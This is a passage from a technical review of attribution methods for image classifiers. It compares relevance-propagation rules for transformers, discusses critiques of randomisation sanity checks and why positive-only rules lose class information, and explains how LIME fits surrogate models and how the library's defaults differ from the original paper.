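Most of the tests in the paper used text or molecules. The only image test used MNIST digits, which Ali and colleagues divided into superpixels and gave to a transformer designed for graphs. With plain gradient × input, the sum of the relevances tended to fall as the class score rose. Conservative propagation brought the sum close to the score, and the small remaining gaps probably came from biases. This made the relevances meaningful as shares of the score, but in this test it did little to improve the ranking of the superpixels. When Ali and colleagues added superpixels to an empty image, most relevant first, the area under the probability curve was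 0.948 with conservative propagation and 0.942 with gradient × input, compared with 0.324 for a random order.

### AttnLRP: split each product and pass through softmax

If the attention weights are treated as constants, a relevance map cannot show why the network gave a patch a large weight. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) therefore propagates relevance to the attention weights as well as the values.

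AttnLRP divides the relevance of a product equally among its factors. If 2 × 3 = 6 has a relevance of 6, each factor gets 3. Gradient × input would give each factor 6, because the gradient for one factor is the other factor, and the total would double to 12. Achtibat and colleagues justify the equal split with the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what each factor adds over every order in which the factors could be set to their values. If both start at zero, the product stays at zero until the last factor is set, so that factor adds the whole 6, and each adds 3 on average. The split doesn't depend on the sizes of the factors, so 0.01 × 600 would also be divided equally.

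In the attention example, the products 0.75 × 4 and 0.25 × 8 have relevances of 3 and 2. The values therefore get 1.5 and 1, and so do the attention weights. The next step is to take the weights' share of 2.5 back through softmax, for which Achtibat and colleagues use a Taylor expansion at the actual input:

R(s_i) = s_i · ( R(p_i) − p_i · Σ_j R(p_j) )

Here s_i is a match score, and R(p_i) is the relevance of the attention weight p_i. The first score gets a relevance of 1.1 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 2.5) = −0.41, which is negative because, as before, a higher score for the first patch would lower the output. The second gets 0 because the score itself is 0. The rule then splits the −0.41 equally between the query and the key.

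Of the original 5, 2.5 − 0.41 = 2.09 remains. Achtibat and colleagues assign the rest to a bias inside softmax. If every match score is zero, softmax still outputs equal positive weights, and they argue that no input should get credit for that constant part. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) accepts this as a possible justification, but points out that the softmax rule is gradient × input for that layer and does not conserve relevance. Earlier versions of LRP forced softmax to conserve relevance, but Achtibat and colleagues found them numerically unstable.

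AttnLRP treats mean subtraction in layer normalisation as a linear step and passes relevance through the division unchanged. Achtibat and colleagues derive this rule from a Taylor expansion around zero, which gives Ali and colleagues' practical fix a theoretical basis. For vision transformers, Achtibat and colleagues also use the γ rule in the linear layers because the ε rule leaves the maps noisy, though γ needs tuning.

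### Relevance for position

Attention by itself ignores where a patch lies in the image, so many vision transformers add a position vector to each patch's token at the start. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, observed that earlier LRP methods assigned relevance only to the patch contents and lost the part belonging to the position. Their method, PA-LRP, keeps both. Suppose one entry of a token is 4, of which 3 comes from the patch and 1 from its position. If the entry has a relevance of 8, the patch gets 6 and the position gets 2.

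Other transformers encode position by rotating the queries and keys inside each attention layer. For these, PA-LRP gives the rotation half of the relevance that reaches each rotated query and key. This works only if relevance passes through the attention weights, so it cannot be combined with conservative propagation. PA-LRP uses AttnLRP's rules for everything except position.

Bakish and colleagues compared PA-LRP with AttnLRP on three sizes of DeiT, a family of vision transformers, using ImageNet photographs. They masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels and measured the area under the accuracy curve. If the least relevant pixels are masked first, a good map should keep accuracy high, and PA-LRP did better on every model. For the predicted class, it scored 55.0 against AttnLRP's 52.2 on the largest model, and 50.1 against 43.8 on the smallest. If the most relevant pixels are masked first,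 accuracy should fall quickly. Here the results were mixed, and PA-LRP did worse in three of six comparisons, by up to 1.2 points. It therefore seems better at identifying the pixels that matter least to the network's prediction than the few that matter most.

PA-LRP's maps also matched object outlines slightly better, with overlap rising from 50.1% to 51.4% on the largest model and from 52.9% to 55.9% on the smallest. This overlap measures plausibility. Adding position relevance makes a map harder to read because a position vector is the same for every image, so a patch can be bright because of where it is instead of what it shows. The final map also adds up only the positive relevances, so its total may not equal the class score even though the propagation rules conserve relevance.

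### Transformers that change resolution

AttnLRP has no rules for some of the steps that distinguish hierarchical vision transformers from ViT and DeiT. ViT and DeiT keep the same grid of patches throughout, while hierarchical models progressively merge neighbouring patches, and many also restrict or replace ordinary attention. For example, Swin applies attention inside small windows that shift between layers, and EfficientViT uses a form of attention without softmax.

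Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, reduce all of them to four kinds of operation:

- **Linear maps** multiply the inputs by fixed weights, and the γ rule applies. Merging patches belongs here, because the network joins four neighbouring tokens into one long list and multiplies it by fixed weights.
- **Products of two input-dependent quantities** include the weighting of values in attention. HiLRP holds one factor fixed and passes all the relevance through the other.
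- **Normalisation and gating** divide or multiply a quantity by a number computed from the input. HiLRP holds that number fixed.
- **Reindexing** only moves numbers around, as when Swin shifts its windows, so the relevance moves with them.

A chain of operations conserves relevance if each operation does, so a programmer can apply relevance propagation to a new network by sorting its layers into these four kinds.

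Nishankar and colleagues compared HiLRP with a simple extension of AttnLRP that uses gradients wherever a rule is missing. On 100 images, they measured performance on the pointing game and the total relevance at the pixels as a share of the class score. This share would be 1 if relevance were perfectly conserved.

| Network | Extended AttnLRP: pointing | Extended AttnLRP: share | HiLRP: pointing | HiLRP: share |
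|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 0.98 | 3.08 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.16 |

The extended version lost all the relevance on four networks and tripled it on the fifth, yet its maps still highlighted the object most of the time. A single normalisation layer without its rule is enough to reduce the total relevance to zero, and the software gives no error, so HiLRP includes a check that stops the program if it finds such a layer. The pointing game would not reveal this problem, and it was an easy test here because most of the objects were large and central.

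With HiLRP, between 23% and 87% of the score also did not reach the pixels in practice, although Nishankar and colleagues verified conservation to machine precision for the individual operations. They attribute the shortfall to the γ rule in the patch-embedding and early convolutional layers. On EfficientViT-B2, γ strongly affects the total that reaches the pixels, as well as the look of the map.

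A separate test compared the maps with estimated Shapley values for segments of 50 images. HiLRP's rank correlation with these values was 0.53 on a small Swin, 0.53 on PVT-v2 and 0.42 on EfficientViT-B2. Grad-CAM, which weights a network's late feature maps by their gradients, scored 0.52, 0.45 and 0.08 on the same networks. The difference was larger than the uncertainty only on EfficientViT, where Grad-CAM's correlation was close to zero.

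The four operations do not cover every architecture. MobileViT-v2 normalises over the entire image, and HiLRP's pointing score on it, 0.86, was its lowest among the hierarchical networks. State-space models, which mix tokens by recurrence instead of attention, would need a fifth rule.

### Averaging and sharper routes

Even on an ordinary vision transformer, pixel-level maps often show a grid along the patch boundaries. In *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) try to remove this grid. DAVE is gradient-based but starts from the same idea as conservative propagation. It splits each layer's slope into the effect of the present weights and the effect of changes in those weights, and drops the second part. For f(x) = x · x at x = 3, the output is 9 and the slope is 6. Half of the slope comes from treating one x as a fixed weight, and the other half from that weight changing. Gradient ×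 input gives 6 × 3 = 18, while DAVE gives 3 × 3 = 9, which equals the output.

DAVE then repeats the calculation on 50 copies of the image, each with a rotation of up to 20 degrees and a little noise. It rotates the results back, averages them and multiplies by the original pixels. Evidence in the object rotates with the image, so it lines up again and remains in the average. The patch grid doesn't rotate with the image, so its pattern ends up at different angles and blurs out. The final map describes the network's behaviour on a range of similar images, and its values no longer have to add up to the score for the original one.

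Wróbel and colleagues tested DAVE on ImageNet with four kinds of standard vision transformer: ViT, DeiT, DeiT III and DINO, which learns without labels. On a grid version of the pointing game, DAVE scored 60.2% on ViT and 65.8% on DeiT III, compared with 58.4% and 53.8% for AttnLRP. It also improved on the built-in explanations of B-cos transformers, which are designed to have interpretable weights. On ViT, however, an older LRP-based method put 80.8% of its attribution inside the object's box, compared with 78.6% for DAVE. In a deletion test that removed the least important pixels first, DAVE kept the class probability steadiest on both ViT and DeiT III. AttnLRP ran without averaging, so it is unclear from these results how much of the gain comes from fixing the weights and how much from averaging.

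*Playing the Network Backward*, the game-theoretic account of the αβ rule, also holds the attention weights fixed. At an attention layer, the players' routes run only through the values. In the basic form of the game, the resulting relevance is the same as applying the αβ rule to the layer as a weighted sum with constant attention weights. The framework adds a temperature setting. A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary αβ rule, and lower temperatures concentrate relevance on the strongest routes.

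The test used ViT-B/16 and 565 photographs with exact object outlines, with each method's settings tuned beforehand on 50 other images. With settings chosen for localisation, the game method scored 0.711 on a measure of how much attribution lies on the object. AttnLRP and LRP with the γ rule both scored 0.644, and the ordinary αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1 scored 0.509. The game method also scored highest on a second collection of photographs without retuning, and on two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, though its lead on ResNet-50 was narrow.

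Sharper routes did not make the maps more faithful. When the test altered the most relevant 20% of pixels first, the area under the score curve was 6.43 for AttnLRP and 7.48 for the game method, where lower is better. Choosing the game's settings for faithfulness reduced its area to 6.78. Small changes to the image also altered the sharp maps far more than those from the ordinary αβ rule, with a max-sensitivity of 0.729 against 0.166. Low temperatures may have removed evidence outside the object that the network used.

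### Should relevance pass through the attention weights?

Researchers still disagree about whether to hold the attention weights fixed or propagate relevance through them, partly because the two approaches explain different things. With the weights fixed, a map shows how the patches produced the score given the attention pattern. Propagating relevance through the weights also credits the parts of the image that shaped that pattern.

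| Work | Through the attention weights? | Image models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | No | Graph transformer on MNIST |
| Achtibat and colleagues | Yes | ViT-B/16 |
| Bakish and colleagues | Yes | DeiT Tiny, Small and Base |
| Nishankar and colleagues | No | ViT, DeiT and several hierarchical transformers |
| Wróbel and colleagues | No | ViT, DeiT, DeiT III, DINO and B-cos |
| *Playing the Network Backward* | No | ViT-B/16, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 |

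Nishankar and colleagues object to AttnLRP's softmax rule because it loses too much relevance. In their comparison, the rule kept 0.29 of the total, while fixing the weights kept 0.82. They call the rule a contrast-enhanced heuristic, though it located objects better in their tests on ViT-B. Achtibat and colleagues would not consider the missing relevance an error, since they deliberately assign it to the softmax bias.

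In the most direct test of faithfulness, Achtibat and colleagues ran both approaches on ViT-B/16. They removed patches from most to least relevant, then in reverse order, and measured the area between the two resulting curves, where higher is better. With the γ rule, AttnLRP scored 6.19 and conservative propagation 6.06. Conservative propagation scored only 2.53 with the ε rule. On this image classifier, the rule for the ordinary linear layers mattered far more than the treatment of attention. The treatment of attention made a bigger difference in the language model Llama 2, where AttnLRP scored 10.93 and conservative propagation 7.85 on predicting the next word of Wikipedia text.

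The game method's localisation score fell from 0.711 to 0.624 when plain gradients passed through the whole attention block, which conflicts with Nishankar and colleagues' result on ViT-B. This procedure is cruder than AttnLRP, which halves the relevance at each product, so the drop is stronger evidence against unmodified gradients than against AttnLRP's rules.

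## How far does a relevance map depend on the classifier, and how far on the chosen rule?

LRP computes a relevance map from a network's weights and activations, using a chosen propagation rule. Under some rules, the map barely changes when random numbers replace most of the trained weights, even though a different network should give a different map. Changing the rule can also greatly change the map for the same network.

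### Replacing the trained weights with random ones

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) computed maps for Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, and then erased what it had learned by replacing its weights with random numbers. They started at the top of the network and worked down to the pixels in 17 steps, computing a new map at each. A map that stays the same throughout cannot explain what the network learned. In a second test, they trained a network to memorise shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

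Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values at every ReLU during the backward pass, hardly changed as the weights became random. Its maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier. A crisp outline of the object is therefore poor evidence that a map reflects the classifier.

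Adebayo and colleagues tested gradient × input, which matches LRP's basic rule in a ReLU network, but did not test LRP itself. In the map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline remained recognisable after several steps of randomising the weights. However, when signs were included, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline persists because the method multiplies the gradients by the pixel values, so the image shows in the map whatever the gradients are. Displaying such a map without its signs removes the part that depends most on the trained weights.

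### Why positive-only rules lose the class

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, applied the test to LRP itself, using 200 images and three networks: VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network trained on CIFAR-10. With α = 1, β = 0, the maps for VGG-16 stayed nearly the same even after some of the convolutional layers had become random. (They also found a bug in the earlier code for guided backpropagation, which had kept its maps identical even when the early layers were random. Its maps still ignored the last layer after the correction.)

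In a second experiment, Sixt and colleagues left the network intact and changed only the class being explained. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. After both maps were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the total absolute difference between them was 0.000371.

The cause is easiest to see with matrices. Each step of LRP down the network multiplies the relevances by a matrix of shares. Suppose every layer has two neurons and the same matrix:

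Z = [ 0.7  0.4 ; 0.3  0.6 ]

The first column holds the shares that the first upper neuron sends to the two neurons below it, 0.7 and 0.3. The second column holds the second upper neuron's shares, 0.4 and 0.6. Each column sums to 1 because relevance is conserved. Suppose also that all of class A's relevance starts on the first upper neuron and all of class B's on the second.

| Layers down | Class A | Class B | Gap at the first neuron |
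|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 0.572, 0.428 | 0.570, 0.430 | 0.002 |

After five layers, the two classes have nearly the same map. The two columns of the matrix product have become almost equal, so the product is close to a rank-one matrix, in which every column is a multiple of a single column. Such a matrix turns any starting relevances into the same pattern and can change only its size or sign. Heatmaps are usually rescaled for display, which also hides the size. A conservation check would not reveal the problem, because each map still adds up to its own class score.

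Sixt and colleagues prove that long products of non-negative matrices tend towards rank one under mild conditions. Each layer mixes the columns before it with positive weights, and such a mixture always lies between the columns it combines, so the range of possible patterns keeps narrowing. The proof excludes neurons that share no inputs, such as distant neurons in a convolutional layer, so the patterns converge first within small areas of the image and only later across the whole of it.

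Negative shares can prevent the convergence. If the columns of Z were (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5), the gap between the classes would double at every layer. After three layers, class A would have relevances of 4.5 and −3.5, and class B would have −3.5 and 4.5. The classes would stay distinct, but the relevances would grow to several times the score being divided. The negative shares that keep basic-rule heatmaps specific to the class are therefore closely tied to the cancellation that makes them noisy.

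### Which rules escape

To measure the convergence without altering any weights, Sixt and colleagues started the backward pass from pairs of random relevances and calculated the cosine similarity of the results in layers closer to the input. Cosine similarity is 1 when two patterns are the same apart from their size. Under the basic rule, the results did not converge, as expected of a method equivalent to gradient × input. With α = 1, β = 0, the median similarity exceeded 0.999999 even in the small six-layer network.

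Allowing some negative relevance did not always prevent convergence, which also occurred with the popular setting α = 2, β = 1. With α = 5, β = 4, convergence was weaker on VGG-16 but still considerable on ResNet-50, and such large values make the maps noisy. Deep Taylor decomposition also converges when it uses the z⁺, w² and zᴮ rules, which produce only non-negative relevance.

The clearest evidence that negative relevance matters comes from DeepLIFT, a related method that explains the difference between an image's score and a reference image's score. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, and it did not converge. When Sixt and colleagues removed only that interaction, it converged too.

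The ε rule shrinks messages but keeps their signs, so the theorem about non-negative matrices does not apply to it. The γ rule lies between the ε rule and the rules that the theorem covers. Suppose classes A and B each start with a relevance of 1 on a different neuron. The same three inputs contribute 4, 2 and −3 to A's neuron, and −3, 2 and 4 to B's.

| γ | Class A's relevance | Class B's relevance | Gap at the first input |
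|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33, 0.67, −1 | −1, 0.67, 1.33 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 0.89, 0.44, −0.33 | −0.33, 0.44, 0.89 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 0.70, 0.35, −0.05 | −0.05, 0.35, 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Very large | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.67 |

Because the gap between the two classes was 1 before this layer, a γ below 2 widens it in this example and a γ above 2 narrows it. The threshold would be different for other contributions, so no single γ is safe for every layer.

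### Flaws in the randomisation test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom had helped to develop LRP, replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They first showed that two tests favoured different methods. Using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three convolutional networks, they blurred the 30 regions rated highest in each map and tracked the class probability. The probability fell much faster for guided backpropagation and several LRP variants than for the gradient, gradient × input or integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank image. Yet the gradient methods did better in the randomisation test.

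One flaw in the randomisation test is its measure of similarity. Both groups of critics used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps patch by patch and gives 1 if they are identical. SSIM depends partly on whether the values in the two patches rise and fall together. Random noise is unrelated to any other map, so a method that returned fresh noise every time would score almost perfectly on the randomisation test. Gradients in deep networks behave much like noise, so a large change after randomisation may mean that a method responds to the weights, or only that its maps are noisy.

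Randomising from the top also leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers do not respond to a patch of plain water, the layers above cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the patch blank both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues demonstrated this with a composite on VGG-16, keeping everything up to layer 12 and randomising the rest five times. The maps still marked the outline of a fish and the contours of fingers and a hat, and they still left the lake and the grass blank.

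They also proved that strong activations in the last trained layer will probably still dominate under random weights. If one group of inputs is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most a 3% chance of outweighing the stronger one at a random neuron. But if there are a hundred times as many weaker inputs as stronger ones, that limit rises to 25%, so the argument is less convincing when a layer has a few strong activations and many weak ones.

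Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, preserve still more of the network's computation when a layer is randomised. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the originals. LRP's map hardly changed, which was correct because the network's output had hardly changed either. This defence of LRP works best for tests that randomise a single layer, since randomising every layer would also destroy what the skip connections carry.

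Other researchers found that the outcome depends on the test's setup. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) gave networks images of two objects, only one of which determined the label. The trained networks' maps highlighted that object, whereas a random network's maps highlighted both. Even guided backpropagation passed this test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the results also depend on how the experimenter draws the random weights.

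Binder and colleagues still accept that changing a network's weights should change its explanations. They conclude that the test can show whether randomising the weights affects a method's maps at all, but cannot be used to rank the methods that pass.

### Attempts to repair the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues proposed two revised sanity checks in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023) and presented them again in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). Both randomise the layers from the bottom up or all at once, so that no random layer receives input from a trained one.

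The first revision, Smooth MPRT, averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing it with the randomised version. This removed part of the advantage of noisy methods, as similarity scores rose sharply for gradient methods and barely changed for LRP with the z⁺ rule. But the largest difference between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Either noise explains only a small part of the difference, or averaging 50 copies does not remove enough noise.

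The second revision, Efficient MPRT, abandons similarity altogether. It sorts a map's values into bins, calculates the entropy (how evenly the values fill the bins), and compares the entropy before and after complete randomisation:

change = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

If the entropy rises from 2 to 2.5, the relative change is 0.25. Hedström and colleagues expect a positive result from a faithful method, because a random network should yield a less orderly map. However, shuffling all the pixels of a map leaves its entropy unchanged, so a score of zero could mean that the map stayed the same or that the relevance moved to entirely different parts of the image.

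They tested ten attribution methods on four combinations of network and image collection. Every method's maps, including those from LRP with the z⁺ rule, changed to some degree, so every method passed the yes-or-no version of the test. But all scored poorly in absolute terms, and none was consistently best. Guided backpropagation now ranked above the plain gradient. In some settings, a map of random numbers ranked slightly above LRP with the ε rule, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

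Hedström and colleagues also rated the tests themselves from 0 to 1, by whether their results stay steady under small disturbances and change under large ones. For a group of methods that included LRP with the z⁺ rule, Efficient MPRT scored 0.740 on MNIST, against 0.600 for the original test. On ImageNet with VGG-16, the two tests scored almost the same for that group, with 0.651 for Efficient MPRT and 0.650 for the original.

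### What survives for composites

These replies weaken the randomisation test much more than they weaken the rank-one argument, which depends on neither the similarity measure nor the random weights. Noise can make two maps look more different than they are, but it cannot make the cat and dog maps nearly identical. Trained lower layers can explain why the carpet is blank for both classes, but not why the cat is as bright on the dog's map as on its own.

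A map can do well in the blurring test even if it has lost class information. Most ImageNet photographs have one main object, and blurring it will lower the score whether or not the map would highlight something else for another class. Sixt and colleagues suggest that collections of single-object images are one reason few researchers had noticed the problem.

The criticism therefore holds when α = 1, β = 0 is used throughout a deep network. Composites, which use different rules in different layers, have to be considered separately. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) describes a composite that Kohlbrenner and colleagues recommended as best practice in 2020. It uses the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the αβ rule in the convolutional layers, sometimes with the flat rule nearest the input.

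Sixt and colleagues tested this kind of composite with α = 1 and α = 2. On VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers at the top, the maps changed when weights were randomized, but mostly because whole areas became stronger or weaker, with little change to the detail inside them. Suppose class A sends a relevance of 3 to the left half of the image and 1 to the right, while class B does the opposite. If the positive-only layers below always divide relevance within each half in the ratio 4 to 3, the maps will correctly show which half matters more to each class but highlight the same details within each half for both classes.

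On ResNet-50, the composite did not solve even the wider problem. The network has only one fully connected layer, and an averaging layer below it sends the same signal to every location. The final feature maps are only 7 by 7, so a few convolutions can mix relevance across the entire image.

Contrastive LRP methods subtract the map of the other classes from that of the target class, which makes the remaining differences visible. Sixt and colleagues found that this increases class sensitivity but does not stop the underlying convergence. In their cat and dog example, the subtraction would have had to rely on a total difference of 0.000371 between the maps.

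The composite in Binder and colleagues' VGG-16 experiment is harder to judge because Sixt and colleagues tested only αβ composites. This one used the γ rule, under which negative relevance survives, with γ falling from 1 to 0.01 across the convolutional layers. The outlines of the fish and the hat may have persisted because the trained lower layers responded to those edges, or because the backward rule would have drawn them for any class. Comparing maps for different classes in the intact network would help to separate these explanations. For now, a composite's map on a network like VGG-16 is better evidence of where the classifier found support for a class than of which details it used there.

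*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that maps made with modified backward rules show the input information that went into the decision, not a score for each input. That could explain why the maps have helped people find faulty cues in classifiers even though they change little when the classifier's weights change. Accepting this interpretation also means giving up the usual reading of a heatmap, in which a brighter pixel counted more for the chosen class.

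*Playing the Network Backward* revisits the randomisation test using its account of LRP as a game. It compares the full sets of routes that relevance takes through the network, rather than two heatmaps. The routes in trained and randomised networks differ even where the heatmaps look alike. Adding up the routes at the pixels can therefore hide real differences in the calculation, and a user who has only the heatmap cannot see them.

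### What LRP's own settings change

The effect of a rule depends on the depth of the network. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that α = 2, β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, while α = 1, β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. Under the first setting, the total absolute relevance can triple at every layer. Under the second, it cannot grow, and *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) presents this setting as an alternative default in computer vision. However, the second setting also loses class information fastest.

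The effect of ε depends on the size of a neuron's total. If every total in a network is four times ε, each layer passes on 80% of its relevance and ten layers pass on 11%. If every total equals ε, ten layers pass on only 0.1%. Multiplying one ReLU layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves every class score the same, but makes the ReLU layer's totals ten times larger relative to ε. Two networks that produce the same class scores for every image can therefore have different maps.

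The positive-only rule has the same weakness even without a constant. Suppose h1 = x1 + x2, h2 = x2 and the score is h1 − h2. The score then equals x1, so x2 has no effect on it. With both inputs at 1, the positive-only rule sends all the relevance, which is 1, to h1, which divides it equally, so x2 gets 0.5. If the same function is written in one layer as score = x1, x2 gets 0. The basic rule gives x2 0 in both versions, because the negative relevance from h2 cancels the positive relevance from h1.

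In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) make relevance maps depend less on how the network is built by rewriting it in a standard form before running LRP. The main step is merging batch normalisation into a neighbouring layer, which is easy when normalisation directly follows a convolution, as in VGG and ResNet. In DenseNet, a ReLU sits between the normalisation and the next convolution, so they first swap the normalisation and the ReLU, adjusting the ReLU's threshold to keep the output the same.

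Rewriting generally improved the maps on VGG, ResNet, EfficientNet and DenseNet, but how much depended on which aspect of quality was measured. It cannot remove every difference between equivalent networks. If h1 and h2 in the example above were ReLU neurons, this method could not merge the two layers, even though the function would be the same for positive inputs.

The relevance map also depends on the chosen rule in vision transformers. The tests on ViT-B/16 showed that the rule for the ordinary linear layers can matter more than the treatment of attention.

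### Tuning a composite

Five candidate settings for each of VGG-16's 16 layers give about 150 billion combinations, so it makes sense to search for good ones automatically. Pahde and colleagues propose guiding the search by measures of faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity and response to a change of class. They note that some of these measures conflict, so the search can produce a different "best" combination for each measure.

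In *EVO-LRP*, Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues (2025) show that changing a rule's parameters can change what the same network seems to rely on. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best candidates found so far, to set α and β or ε separately in each layer of VGG-16, tuning on 64 ImageNet images. The αβ maps covered broad regions when tuned for faithfulness or stability, but showed thin object outlines with sharp positive and negative edges when tuned for sparseness, meaning relevance concentrated on few pixels.

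Zhang and colleagues report plausible stability results. Average sensitivity, the typical change in a map when a little noise is added to the image, was 0.27 for the tuned αβ rule and 0.85 for the tuned ε rule, compared with 1.16 for the untuned basic rule. Their faithfulness results are harder to accept, because they define faithfulness as the absolute value of a correlation, which cannot exceed 1, yet report 1.46 for the tuned αβ rule. Their printed formula for sparseness also gives larger values to more spread-out maps, the opposite of what they intend. They describe the tuned maps as sensitive to the class, but none of the three measures they optimised compares one class with another.

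Even a correctly calculated measure may be a poor target for tuning. Nishankar and colleagues compared 14 attribution methods on 10 architectures and found faithfulness correlation indistinguishable from noise wherever it was defined. They attribute this to the robustness of modern vision transformers, whose predictions often don't change when an important region is masked. A search that maximised this score would mostly select maps that scored well by chance. Tuning for localisation can favour maps that only highlight the centre of the image. On their collections of large, centred objects, a fixed bright spot in the middle achieved nearly the highest possible score on the pointing game.

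Tuning a method to the randomisation test is also risky. Binder and colleagues (2023) warn in the published version of their reply that choosing the settings whose maps change most under random weights may select the noisiest ones. Tuning by eye instead favours smooth maps that outline the object, and an edge detector or a positive-only rule can produce such maps while depending little on the classifier.

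Sarpong and Commey include modified backward rules among the hidden choices a paper must report before readers can interpret its maps. For LRP, that means reporting each layer's rule and constants, and how the researchers chose them. Nishankar and colleagues go further and report how much relevance reaches the pixels in every setting they tried, not only the best one.

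## How does LIME explain an image, and what do its numbers measure?

LIME fits a simple formula to the classifier's outputs on partly hidden images, so unlike LRP, it needs no rules for the network's layers. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. Their meaning depends on which altered images LIME tries, what replaces the hidden parts, and how well a simple formula can describe the classifier.

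### The objective: a close fit and a short explanation

Ribeiro and colleagues define an explanation as the surrogate model g that makes the following sum as small as possible:

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the classifier's probability for the chosen class, and g is a model simple enough for people to understand, such as a linear model or a shallow decision tree. L measures how badly g reproduces f on altered versions of the image. Ω measures how complicated g is, and is included because a model with hundreds of terms might fit f closely but be too complicated to understand.

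The inputs to g are not pixels. LIME cuts the image into d superpixels and describes each altered image by a mask z, a list with a 1 for every visible superpixel and a 0 for every hidden one. A linear surrogate is then

g(z) = β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + β_d z_d

with one coefficient β for each superpixel and a constant β₀, the intercept. The fitting error is a weighted sum of squares over all the masks:

L = Σ_z π(z) · ( f(z) − g(z) )²

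π(z) = exp( −D² / σ² )

D is the distance between the original and the masked image, and σ is the kernel width. The original image has a weight of 1. A masked image at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at distance 2σ has a weight of 0.02.

Ribeiro and colleagues set the penalty Ω to zero if at most K coefficients are nonzero, and to infinity otherwise. Finding the best K superpixels exactly would mean comparing every possible set, and there are about 75 billion ways to choose 10 superpixels from 60. They therefore choose the K superpixels with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to exactly zero, and then refit their coefficients by ordinary least squares.

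### The steps, in the paper and in the library

An explanation takes seven steps:

1. Cut the image into superpixels.
2. Draw a large number of random masks.
3. Build an image for each mask, filling the hidden superpixels from a replacement image.
4. Run the classifier on every masked image and record its probability for the class.
5. Weight each result by how close the masked image is to the original.
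6. Fit the surrogate model.
7. Show the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients.

Most people who run LIME use the open-source library, whose defaults differ from the 2016 paper at nearly every step. The library's documentation gives some of these defaults, and *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the sampling in detail.

| Step | Ribeiro and colleagues | Library defaults |
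|---|---|---|
| Superpixels | Any standard algorithm | Quickshift |
| Masks | Draw the number of visible superpixels at random, then draw which ones | Hide each superpixel with probability ½ |
| Replacement image | Grey | Mean colour of each superpixel |
| Number of masks | 15,000 in the main text experiments | 1,000 |
| Distance | Euclidean (L2) distance for images | Cosine distance between masks |
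| Kernel width | Cross-validation in the text experiments | 0.25 |
| Fit | Lasso, then least squares on K superpixels | Ridge regression on all superpixels |
| Display | K = 10 in the guitar example | Five most positive superpixels |

Quickshift treats each pixel as a point in five dimensions, three for colour and two for position. It estimates how densely the points cluster around each pixel, links the pixel to its nearest neighbour in a denser spot, and cuts the links that are too long. Each group of pixels that remains linked is a superpixel. The user therefore doesn't choose the number of superpixels directly. The photographs that Garreau and Mardaoui explained had about 60 superpixels on average.

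Snyk's *How to use the lime.wrappers.scikit_image.SegmentationAlgorithm function in lime* reproduces the library's source code, which by default runs quickshift with a smoothing scale of 4, a longest permitted link of 200 and a balance between colour and position of 0.2. The code also draws a new random seed for the segmentation unless the user fixes one. The page's examples from other people's projects depart from these defaults. One uses a smoothing scale of 1, black replacement and 10,000 masks, and another replaces quickshift with SLIC, which lets the user request a number of superpixels. The "LIME" maps in two papers may therefore come from rather different procedures.

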